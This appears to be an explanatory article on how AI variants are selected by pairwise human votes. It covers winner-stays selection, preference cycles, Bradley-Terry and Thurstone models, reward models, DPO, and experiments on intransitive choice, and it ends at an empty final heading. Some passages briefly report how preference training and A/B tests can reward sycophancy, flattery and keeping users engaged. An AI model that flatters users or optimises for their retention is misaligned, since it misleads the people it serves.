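# Intransitive human preferences and the selection of AI variants by repeated pairwise comparison

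## Choosing between AI variants two at a time

Pairwise comparison ranks or selects things by showing them to judges two at a time and asking which is better. Psychologists have used it to measure preferences since the 1920s. Developers of AI systems now use it to compare versions of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because much of what they want from a response, such as clarity, tone and usefulness, can't be checked against a correct answer. People can usually say which of two poems they like more, even if they would give the same poem different marks out of ten on different days.

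Developers often use pairwise comparisons to select AI systems as well as to measure them. They keep the version that people prefer, compare it with the next version, and repeat. The result depends on whether the judges' preferences fit together into a consistent order. Each version compared is a variant. It may be a checkpoint (a copy of a model saved at some point in its training), a fine-tune (a model that developers have trained further on extra data), or the same model with a different prompt.

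### From votes to a win rate

On Arena (originally Chatbot Arena), a public website that began in 2023 as a UC Berkeley research project, a visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists the four voting options during the period it covers: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports over 240,000 votes. By June 2026 the total had passed 10 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

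The votes on a pair of variants give each one a win rate, which is the share of comparisons it wins. If A takes 120 of 200 votes against B, A's win rate is 60% and B's is 40%. Some evaluators drop ties, and others count each tie as half a win for both variants. With 90 votes for A, 70 for B and 40 ties, A's win rate is 56% without the ties and 55% if they count as half wins.

A win rate measures how often one variant is preferred to another specific variant. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a variant's average win rate over many opponents does not account for how strong those opponents were. For its public ranking, Arena instead converts the votes into Bradley-Terry scores, one number per model.

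A win rate is also only an estimate. With n independent votes on an evenly matched pair, its standard error is 0.5/√n, which is 5 percentage points for 100 votes and 1.6 for 1,000. Successive versions of one product can be very closely matched. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. During development, annotators compared new pre-launch versions with their immediate predecessors, and the newer version's win rate ranged from 50.2% to 52.5%. It takes about 1,600 independent votes to separate 52.5% from 50% by two standard errors, and about 250,000 to separate 50.2%.

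### The winner-stays procedure

Winner-stays selection is a short algorithm:

1. Make some variant the incumbent, the one currently kept.
2. Pick another variant as the challenger.
3. Show judges outputs from both and count the votes.
4. If the challenger's win rate is above a threshold, normally 50%, make it the new incumbent. Otherwise keep the old one.
5. Return to step 2.

The rule does not specify where challengers come from or whether losers can compete again. Developers may draw challengers from a fixed list or build each one new, typically by modifying the incumbent. Only the identity of the incumbent carries over from one contest to the next, with no record of which variants it beat or by how much.

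A round robin, by contrast, compares every variant with every other, which takes N(N−1)/2 pairings for N variants. Ten variants therefore require 45 pairings, while one winner-stays pass through the same list requires only nine, as does a knockout tournament. In a knockout with eight entrants, any champion must win three matches. In a winner-stays pass through eight variants, the first incumbent must win seven in a row to survive, while the last challenger has to win only once. A knockout organiser also needs the full list of entrants before drawing the bracket. Winner-stays requires only the next challenger, so it suits a company that doesn't yet know what it will build later.

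*Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) uses the terms incumbent and challenger in studying how a recommendation service might learn a user's tastes by offering two items at a time. Its algorithm, Winner Stays, is less sensitive to chance than the simple rule above. It tallies each item's wins minus losses and keeps the same pair duelling until one is clearly ahead. The winner then faces an item that has not yet played in that round. Once every item has played, a new round begins with the tallies carried over. A long-standing incumbent therefore starts each contest with a large lead, and a challenger must win many more duels than it loses to displace it. Late in the process, one unlucky vote cannot unseat a good item, whereas it can under a rule that takes one vote per contest and keeps no tally.

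### Where developers do something like it

Some programs that learn board games by playing against themselves have used the strict form of the procedure. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, generated its training games with the best player found so far. After each iteration of training, a new player faced that best player and replaced it if it won by a margin of 55%, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped the contest and used the latest network. KataGo, another Go program, kept a lighter version, in which a candidate had to win at least 100 of 200 games (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019). This test is fairly loose. A candidate exactly as strong as the incumbent passes about 53% of the time, and one whose true win rate is 47% still passes roughly one time in five.

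The resemblance is looser when people are the judges. Companies test new versions on live users before a full release, usually with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one. Meta gave each arm about 10% of traffic and read the results after a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes tests on a small number of users that draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The old version is the incumbent and the new one is the challenger, but users in a pure A/B test don't need to see both, so the "vote" is a difference between two groups of people. Companies also consider more than the vote. OpenAI runs safety evaluations and has experts try the model by hand. Meta required automated checks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), and Nie and colleagues list one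 version as deployed even though depth of engagement fell by 2.9% in its test. User approval can still decide the outcome. In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o on the basis of favourable user tests, despite some expert testers' unease, and withdrew it within days.

Public voting sites resemble winner-stays selection less closely. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site draws publicly available models with roughly uniform probability, and a model that loses a vote stays in the pool for later comparisons. This is close to a round robin with randomly sampled pairings. The companies do the selecting. They can enter several unreleased variants under anonymous labels, wait for at least 1,000 votes on each, and decide what to release. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before its Llama 4 release. Choosing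 the top scorer from a batch isn't winner-stays, but the choice still depends on human votes. Arena disputes how much this inflates scores and defends the practice, arguing that a good benchmark should help providers find their best model.

The remaining case is preference training in repeated rounds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. They then repeat the process with the improved model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, describes training the best model available and using it to collect the next comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta ran six such rounds for Llama 3, sampling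 the two answers to each prompt from two different models. People vote on answers in this process, so no vote directly selects or rejects a model. The variant that *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) calls periodic RLHF has no incumbent model at all. Each new model supplies answers for the next batch of choices, but training then restarts from the original model on all the data so far, so only the record of people's choices carries over from round to round.

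So none of the three is winner-stays in the strict sense. Meta's pre-launch sequence, with each version facing its immediate predecessor, comes closest.

### Cycles and Condorcet winners

A beats B when A's win rate against B is above 50%. The results are transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. If the results are transitive and there are no exact ties, the variants can be ranked in a single order from best to worst. In a cycle, or intransitivity, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. The same terms apply to one person's choices, with "prefers" in place of "beats".

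A Condorcet winner is a variant that beats each of the others in a majority of their pairwise comparisons. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in the eighteenth century that majority votes can form cycles. If the results are transitive and have no ties, the variant at the top of the order is the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner can also exist when other variants form a cycle. If D beats A, B and C, then D is the Condorcet winner even if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

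Consider three variants and a pool of judges who fall into three groups.

| Share of judges | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 20% | B | C | A |
| 40% | C | A | B |

To find a win rate, add up the groups that place one variant above the other.

- A against B: the A-B-C group and the C-A-B group prefer A, so A wins with 40% + 40% = 80%.
- B against C: the A-B-C group and the B-C-A group prefer B, so B wins with 40% + 20% = 60%.
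- C against A: the B-C-A group and the C-A-B group prefer C, so C wins with 20% + 40% = 60%.

No variant is a Condorcet winner, because each loses to one of the others. Every judge's own ranking is transitive, so the cycle comes only from combining their votes.

Suppose the developers run winner-stays with these judges and A is the first incumbent. B challenges A and loses, then C replaces A with 60% support. If B is allowed to return, it replaces C with 60%, and if A then returns, it replaces B with 80%. After four contests and three replacements, the developers are back to the variant they started with. Each replacement had a clear majority, so a log of the contests would look like a series of solid improvements. If losers never return, the procedure stops at C after two contests without comparing B with C, so its records contain no evidence of a cycle.

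Comparing successive versions with the same outside model is a partial safeguard against going in circles. Nie and colleagues report that Meta's evaluators compared new versions with OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as with older versions, and that the win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh. If the sequence had returned to its starting point, that win rate would have been about the same as before. The rise is therefore decent evidence that the sequence was not going in circles, at least between those versions.

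### Three faults that look alike

Cycles are easy to confuse with two other problems, and the remedies differ.

In the example above, the votes are accurate and repeatable. Asking the same judges again next week would give 80%, 60% and 60% again, and collecting ten times as many votes would only make the cycle more certain. What is missing is a best variant, in the majority sense, for the procedure to find. (Small samples can also produce cycles by accident. Take three equally good variants and give each pair to its own panel, with an odd number of judges who in effect toss coins: a quarter of the time the three results form a cycle. More votes do help against that kind.)

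Preferences can also change with the presentation. The same judge might pick variant A over variant B when A's answer is on the left, but B when A's answer is on the right, or might choose differently when the question or the other options on screen change. Evaluators take precautions against this, such as hiding the models' names, as Arena does. Meta's annotators compared two models over a whole conversation, continuing after each turn from a randomly chosen answer so that the earlier turns would not favour either model. Results can also depend on which kind of verdict is counted. Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. In 2024 it rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's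 share of the decisive votes showed no trend. A company that tracked only the "both are bad" votes would have concluded that its unchanged model was getting worse.

Judges who are consistent and ignore the layout can still reward the wrong thing. A comparison artifact is a feature such as length, formatting or flattery that wins comparisons without making the output better by the standard the comparison is meant to measure. Nie and colleagues filtered their training pairs by differences in length and number of emojis so that their preference model would not learn to rely on such features. Users may also systematically favour sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), optimism or emotional warmth. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes repeated training on those preferences as a plausible way for a model to drift towards ever stronger forms of a trait, but allows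 that users may stop liking the trait at the extreme. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* raises a related worry that live tests select for keeping people on the product whether or not it helps them. These problems can all occur without a preference cycle. If judges always prefer the longer answer, their preferences are transitive, the most long-winded variant is the Condorcet winner, and winner-stays will find it.

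A bias towards new variants can look like intransitive preferences. Suppose an interface labels the challenger "new" and judges tend to favour whichever variant has the label. Then B beats A, C beats B, and A, reintroduced as the challenger, beats C. These results form a cycle even though the judges' preferences among the variants are not cyclic, either individually or in the aggregate. Running the same pairs again with the label on the other variant would distinguish the two cases, because a real cycle would persist and one caused by the label would reverse direction.

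## Random-utility models and the Bradley-Terry score

Judges who see the same two outputs twice don't always pick the same one, and different judges disagree. A random-utility model accounts for both. It assigns each option a utility, which measures how much the judge values it and varies at random from one choice to the next. The judge picks the option with the higher utility at the time. Whether a random-utility model allows majority cycles depends on how the utilities vary. The Bradley-Terry model, which is used for Arena's scores and most reward models, does not allow them.

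### Thurstone's fluctuating impressions

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone set out to turn judgments such as "this handwriting is better than that" into distances on a scale. A person who compares the same two samples many times does not always give the same answer, so Thurstone inferred that the impression each sample makes varies. He spaced the scale so that the impressions of any one sample follow a normal distribution, and used the centre of that distribution as the sample's position.

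The difference between two such impressions is normal too, which gives the general law:

S(A) − S(B) = z · √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2r·σ(A)·σ(B))

Here S is a position on the scale, σ is the spread of the impressions, and z is the point at which the standard normal curve reaches A's observed win rate over B. The correlation r allows the two impressions to move together. A judge in a generous mood thinks better of both samples, which makes r positive. If one unusually fine sample makes its neighbour look worse, r is negative. A separate r for every pair would leave more unknowns than observations, so Thurstone offered simpler versions. The simplest, Case V, sets r to 0 and every σ to 1:

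P(A beats B) = Φ((S(A) − S(B)) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A win rate of 80% puts A 1.19 units above B, and a win rate of 60% corresponds to 0.36 units.

### Bradley-Terry scores and Luce's axiom

The Bradley-Terry model gives each variant a positive strength w and makes the win rate a simple ratio:

P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

A variant of strength 3 beats a variant of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo first described the model in 1928, for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. The Bradley-Terry score is the logarithm of the strength, s = ln w. In terms of scores the model becomes

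ln(P / (1 − P)) = s(A) − s(B)

The left-hand side is the log-odds that A beats B. Bradley-Terry differs from Case V only in using a logistic curve instead of a normal one, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted results are usually very similar. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 60%. The odds multiply under Bradley-Terry, 4 × 1.5 = 6, so A should beat C in 6 of 7 comparisons, or 85.7%. Case V predicts 86.3%.

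In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula from an assumption about choices among any number of options. Luce's choice axiom concerns what happens when some options leave the menu. If T is the full menu and S a smaller one, then

P(choose i from S) = P(choose i from T) / (the sum of P(choose k from T) over every k in S)

The removed options' shares go to the remaining options in proportion to the shares they already had, so the ratio between any two remaining options doesn't change. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. If w(i) is option i's share when the full menu is available, the probability of choosing i from a smaller menu S is P(choose i from S) = w(i) / (the sum of w over S). For a menu of two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

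The three groups of judges from the earlier example break the axiom badly. With all three variants on offer, 40% would choose A, 20% B and 40% C. Removing A should therefore leave B with 20/(20 + 40), or 33%, against C. In fact B wins 60%, because everyone who liked A best ranks B second. (Near-copies break the axiom too, since they draw on the same supporters.)

### Why Gumbel noise gives the logistic curve

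The economist Daniel McFadden connected Luce's formula to random utility in his conditional logit model of 1974. He wrote a person's utility for an option as v + ε, where v depends on things an analyst can measure, such as the time and cost of a journey by car or bus, and ε is that person's own taste. According to the Nobel Prize (2000) background paper on his work, psychologists had treated choice itself as random, whereas McFadden assumed that people know exactly what they want and only the analyst is uncertain.

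McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that one person drawing a new set of utilities for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different utilities, each making one choice. A 60% win rate in pooled votes could therefore come from judges who each waver or from a population firmly divided 60 to 40.

To get the logistic formula, suppose that each ε is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a Gumbel draw is at most x is exp(−e^(−x)). Adding a score s shifts the curve to the right. With a = e^s(A) and b = e^s(B):

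1. The probability that A's utility is at most x is exp(−a·e^(−x)). For B it is exp(−b·e^(−x)).
2. Differentiating the first expression gives the density of A's utility at x, which is a·e^(−x)·exp(−a·e^(−x)).
3. A wins if its utility is x and B's is lower. Multiply A's density at x by the probability that B's utility is below x, then add up over all x:

 P(A beats B) = ∫ a·e^(−x)·exp(−(a + b)·e^(−x)) dx

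4. If the first factor were a + b instead of a, the integrand would be the density of a Gumbel variable with strength a + b, and the integral would be 1. So the answer is a/(a + b).

That is the Bradley-Terry formula. The same argument with more options gives Luce's formula and the conditional logit, P(i) = e^v(i) / (the sum of e^v(j) over all the options). McFadden reports that the converse holds as well: if the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, only Gumbel noise produces Luce's formula. (He calls it Weibull, a name that now belongs to a different distribution.)

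The choice between the two kinds of noise also has a psychological rationale, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to work by Thompson and Singh in 1967. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, it is approximately normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If the strongest single stimulus determines the impression, it typically follows a Gumbel distribution, which gives Bradley-Terry. The two models make such similar predictions that win rates are unlikely to settle which explanation is right.

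### Fitting scores to votes

The usual way to estimate the scores is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores under which the observed votes would have been most probable. If c(i, j) is the number of times i beat j, the quantity to maximise is

the sum over all ordered pairs of c(i, j) · ln P(i beats j)

With only two variants, the difference in scores can be calculated directly. If A takes 120 of 200 votes, its score is ln(120/80) = 0.405 above B's. With more variants, a computer improves a starting guess step by step. The likelihood function has a single peak, so the starting guess doesn't matter. At the peak, each variant's actual number of wins equals the number predicted from the fitted scores, given which variants it faced and how often.

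The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves all the win rates unchanged. A variant that has never lost has no finite estimate, because a higher score always fits its record better. The scores are all finite only if, however the variants are divided into two groups, some variant in each group has beaten one in the other.

For a given schedule of comparisons, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores depend only on each variant's total wins. If the votes include one for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A, reversing all three reverses the cycle but doesn't change any variant's total, so the scores stay the same.

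Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same curve on a different scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. A 60% win rate is a gap of about 70 points. In the online version the ratings change after every game:

new rating = old rating + K · (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the win probability that the current ratings imply, and K is a constant, often 32 in examples. Each update is one small gradient step that increases the likelihood of the latest game alone, whereas maximum likelihood estimation fits the ratings to all the games together.

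The order of the games affects online Elo ratings. If A and B both start at 1500 with K = 32 and A wins the first game, the ratings become 1516 and 1484. A's expected result in the second game is then 0.546, so if B wins it, A loses 17.5 points and finishes at 1498.5, behind B at 1501.5. If B had won first and A second, A would have finished ahead. Maximum likelihood gives the two equal scores in either case. With a fixed K, the ratings also never settle, because the latest game counts for as much after 10,000 games as after ten. This is useful for rating chess players, who improve and decline, but has little benefit for a saved copy of a model, whose ability doesn't change.

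### What a single score forbids

Since Bradley-Terry log-odds are differences between scores, they cancel around any loop:

(s(A) − s(B)) + (s(B) − s(C)) + (s(C) − s(A)) = 0

In the example, the win rates around the cycle are 80%, 60% and 60%. Their log-odds are 1.39, 0.41 and 0.41, which sum to about 2.20. Under any set of Bradley-Terry scores, the log-odds around a cycle sum to exactly zero, so no set of scores can reproduce all three win rates.

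Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of three variants, there are scores that reproduce all the win rates. One such set gives one variant a score of 0 and every other variant its log-odds of beating it.

Hamilton and colleagues give an equivalent rule in terms of probabilities. If three independent judges each compare a different pair, Bradley-Terry implies that their verdicts are as likely to form a cycle in one direction as in the other. In the example, the chance of A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 28.8%, while the chance of the reverse cycle is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 3.2%. The first cycle is therefore 9 times as likely as the second, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20.

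The loop condition rules out much more than cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. The order is transitive, but given the first two rates, Bradley-Terry requires A to beat C 69% of the time.

Stochastic transitivity is a family of weaker conditions that drop the exact arithmetic. Each form starts with A winning at least half its comparisons with B, and B at least half of its comparisons with C. They differ in what they then require of A against C:

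- Weak stochastic transitivity: A wins at least half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: A's win rate is at least the smaller of the other two.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: A's win rate is at least the larger of the other two.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) uses strict inequalities and illustrates the conditions with win rates of 60% for one pair and 80% for the other. A's win rate over C must exceed 50% for the weak form, 60% for the moderate form and 80% for the strong form. The judges in the running example fail all three, since A wins only 40% of the time against C.

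Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's Case V both satisfy the strong form, as does any model in which every option's noise is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. In such a model, the win rate depends only on the gap between the two options' average utilities. It is 50% when the gap is zero and never falls as the gap grows. If A's average utility is above B's and B's is above C's, the gap from A to C is the sum of the other two gaps, so A's win rate over C is at least as high as A's over B and B's over C.

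The strong form can fail if some options have noisier utilities than others. Suppose that impressions of A and C have a spread of 3 while B always makes the same impression, and that the averages are 3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0 for C. Then A beats B 82% of the time and B beats C 54% of the time, but A beats C only 76% of the time. The gap in averages is wider between A and C than between A and B, but C's fluctuations add noise to the comparison. Thurstone's general law still excludes majority cycles, whatever the spreads and correlations, because the difference between two utilities is normal and therefore symmetric, so the option with the higher average always wins the majority. The law also always satisfies the moderate form.

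### Mixtures of rankings can cycle

Random-utility models in general allow majority cycles. The models above rule them out because of their assumptions about the noise. A general random-utility model requires only that each choice follow some transitive ranking, drawn from any mix of rankings. The running example, with its three groups of judges, is such a model. Thurstone thought the normal assumption was safe for a group of judges unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements" of the samples.

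One person can produce the same pattern. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library 20 times out of 30, the library over the coffee shop 20 times out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times out of 30. She chooses whichever is closer to where she taught that day, and she teaches in three different buildings, so her preferences are transitive on any given day but change with the building.

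Mixtures do have a limit, however. For three options there are six possible rankings, and no ranking can place A over B, B over C and C over A all at once. Each ranking agrees with at most two of the three. Averaging over any mix therefore gives

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2

The same argument applied to the reverse cycle shows that the sum is at least 1. Psychologists call this the triangle inequality and usually write it as P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1. The three win rates in a cycle can all be 66%, but they can't all be 70%. McFadden's survey gives the general principle that the probabilities of any list of choices can't add up to more than the largest number of those choices that a single consistent ranking could produce.

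The running example is exactly at the limit, since 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2. Each of its three rankings agrees with exactly two steps of the cycle, while the other three possible rankings agree with only one. The win rates alone therefore determine how many judges hold each ranking. The 20% who vote against A over B must be the B-C-A group, the 40% who vote against B over C must be the C-A-B group, and the rest must be A-B-C. Win rates usually don't determine the rankings in this way. If all three were 50%, for example, the judges could be half A-B-C and half C-B-A, or spread evenly over all six rankings.

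The triangle inequality can also fail when there is no majority cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second advisor who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but the sum around the loop is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which no mix of rankings can produce. With the same first two rates, an advisor choosing by transitive rankings would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

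Weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality do not imply each other. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, apply both to 20 language models' choices between gambles. They note that for up to five options, the triangle inequalities for every set of three fully describe what mixtures allow. Six or more options require further conditions.

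### The same likelihood in reward models and DPO

In RLHF, the reward model normally uses the Bradley-Terry formula. Given a prompt x and two answers, it predicts

P(answer 1 preferred) = logistic(r(x, answer 1) − r(x, answer 2))

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and r is the reward. Training minimises the average of −ln logistic(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)), which is the same as maximising the Bradley-Terry likelihood. On a leaderboard each variant has one score, and the fitting program can set it freely. Here a neural network computes a score for each answer from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

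Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same likelihood without a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the derivation. RLHF normally seeks the highest average reward minus a penalty, β times a measure of how far the new model has moved from the original. Let q(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to some prompt, and p(y) the probability under the best new model. The solution is

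p(y) = q(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β · ln(p(y)/q(y)) + β · ln Z. The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

−ln logistic(β · ln(p(winner)/q(winner)) − β · ln(p(loser)/q(loser)))

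Developers can minimise this directly by adjusting the language model, whose probabilities now serve as the scores. A small β lets those probabilities move far from their original values. With β = 0.1, fitting an 80% preference between two answers means multiplying the original odds between them by 4¹⁰, or about a million. In a long answer, small changes in the probabilities of hundreds of words can produce a change that large.

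Reward models and DPO both assign one number to each answer to a given prompt, so the loop condition applies to both. If people preferred answer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time, neither method could match all three win rates, however large the network or the set of votes.

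## Whether individual people choose in cycles

Pooled votes can cycle even if every judge is consistent. Psychologists have studied whether one person's preferences can cycle, mostly by asking people to choose repeatedly between small gambles.

People who compare options feature by feature and then combine the differences can have cyclic preferences. This can't happen if they first work out an overall value for each option and then compare the values, because numbers have an order.

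### Four rules that produce cycles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied people who ignore small differences. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, list the five gambles from his main experiment:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
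| Prize | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |

Suppose a person chooses the option with the better chance of winning, unless the chances differ by less than 4/24, in which case they choose the larger prize. This person prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. But the chances for A and E differ by 4/24, so the person prefers E to A, which completes a cycle. Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. Similarly, a judge of AI variants who ignored small losses of accuracy could accept a series of variants, each friendlier and slightly less accurate than the one before, and still prefer the original to the last.

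Another rule is to count the features on which each option is ahead. Take three tickets whose prizes depend on the colour of a marble drawn from an urn, with each colour equally likely:

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| B | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| C | $10 | $30 | $20 |

A pays more than B on two of the three colours, B pays more than C on two, and C pays more than A on two. The columns could also be ratings of three answers for accuracy, clarity and tone.

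Regret can produce a cycle in the opposite direction. If the marble is blue, someone who chose A over B gets $10 and could have had $30. In regret theory, a large difference like this counts more than proportionally. If the weight is the square of the difference, A's two advantages over B count for 10² + 10² = 200 and its one disadvantage counts for 20² = 400, so the person prefers B. By the same arithmetic, the person prefers C to B and A to C.

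Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, covers both rules with one formula:

advantage of x over y = the sum over i of sign(x(i) − y(i)) · |u(x(i)) − u(y(i))|^β

Here x(i) is what option x pays on colour i, and u is the utility of money. With β = 1 the formula reduces to expected utility, which never produces cycles. Values of β above 1 represent regret. As β approaches 0, all differences count equally, and the formula becomes a count of the colours on which each option pays more.

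The last rule is to choose whichever option is more likely to turn out better. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built gambles around this rule, each with three equally likely prizes. In one set, X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5. Each gamble has its own draw. X beats Y and Y beats Z, each with probability 2/3. Z beats X with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, because it wins whenever it pays £27 and also when it pays £5 and X pays £3. This "probable winner" rule makes sense for an investor who earns a bonus only for beating a rival. However, in a cycle of three independent gambles, the smallest of the three winning probabilities can't exceed 61.8%.

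### Tversky's experiment and its reanalysis

Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to cycles. Each faced all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with unrelated choices in between to stop them from answering from memory. He took a person to prefer A to B if they chose A in most of the 20 trials, and concluded that some of the eight had cyclic preferences.

Regenwetter and colleagues reject that conclusion. They note that a 1985 reanalysis found only one of Tversky's violations statistically significant. They also object to the criterion, because someone whose preferences are transitive but change from trial to trial can fail it. They instead tested the triangle inequality, which every mix of rankings satisfies. Six of the eight participants violated it, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount.

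They then applied the same test to 107 sets of pooled data from other studies. Twelve violated the inequality, four of them significantly, about as many as chance alone would produce at the 5% level. Finally, they repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students, who chose between updated versions of his gambles, cash gambles with equal expected values, and gambles for goods such as sandwiches and film rentals. One student violated the inequality significantly in both cash sets, and nobody did for goods. In simulations, the test detected about 77% of randomly chosen violations, so it wasn't especially weak.

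Other large studies also found few cycles of Tversky's kind. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, tested 1,405 people and found that very few systematically violated transitivity. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit any lexicographic semiorder.

### Error, changing preferences and true cycles

A cycle in someone's recorded choices has three possible sources. The person may have made a mistake, may have changed from one transitive ranking to another between choices, or may really have cyclic preferences.

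Mistakes alone can make one cycle more common than its reverse. Suppose a person always ranks A above B above C but gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. In one pass through the three pairs, they choose A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%. They choose the reverse cycle with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%. An excess of cycles in one direction is therefore not enough to show that a person has cyclic preferences, though some researchers used to treat it as a sign of them.

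Mistakes can also violate the triangle inequality. Birnbaum shows that one fixed ranking with error rates of 10%, 10% and 30% gives the advisor's choice rates of 90%, 90% and 70%, which no mix of rankings could produce without errors. But true cycles can pass the test. If a person is in one cycle a third of the time, in the reverse cycle a third of the time, and otherwise ranks A above B above C, they choose A over B, B over C and A over C two thirds of the time each. These rates look transitive, although the person's preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

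Birnbaum's remedy, the true-and-error model, requires people to face each choice at least twice in a short session. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers A to B, and e the probability of a mistake. If true preferences stay the same within the session and mistakes are independent, then

P(A both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(one A and one B) = 2e(1 − e)

When people answer the same question twice, the share of answers they reverse gives the error rate, e. If they reverse 18% of their answers, e is 10%. Three pairs, each shown twice, allow 64 possible sets of answers. A researcher can use the frequency of each set to estimate an error rate for every pair and the probabilities of the eight possible preference patterns, two of which are cycles. To test for transitivity, the researcher checks whether the model fits the data significantly worse when both cycles have probability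 zero.

| Test | Result that suggests a cycle | Other causes of that result | True cycles it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting cycles | Many cycles, or more in one direction | Error, changing preferences | Equal numbers in both directions, if only the imbalance counts |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | A person's majority choices cycle | Changing preferences | Cycles outweighed by other patterns |
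| Triangle inequality | Rates around the loop add up to more than 2 or less than 1 | Unequal error rates | Mixtures that include opposite cycles |
| True-and-error model | The data need a cycle even after allowing for error | Errors that the model describes wrongly | Cycles too rare for the number of sessions |

Low counts of cycles don't prove much either. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, consider a person who has no ranking at all. To compare two gambles, this person draws one outcome from each and picks the gamble whose outcome is better, with fresh draws for every pair. For X, Y and Z above, the probability of a cycle in either direction is

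2/3 × 2/3 × 5/9 + 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/9 = 8/27, or 29.6%

They prove that no three gambles give a higher figure. For a person who draws a complete ranking at random before each choice, the ceiling is one third. Tossing a coin for every pair gives 25%. A researcher who finds that three quarters of the triples are transitive has therefore found no more order than coin tosses would produce, and even a lower rate of cycles could come from random draws between options of clearly different quality. (This applies to sets of three. As the number of equally good options grows, random comparisons become almost certain to contain a cycle.)

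### Experiments with probable-winner gambles

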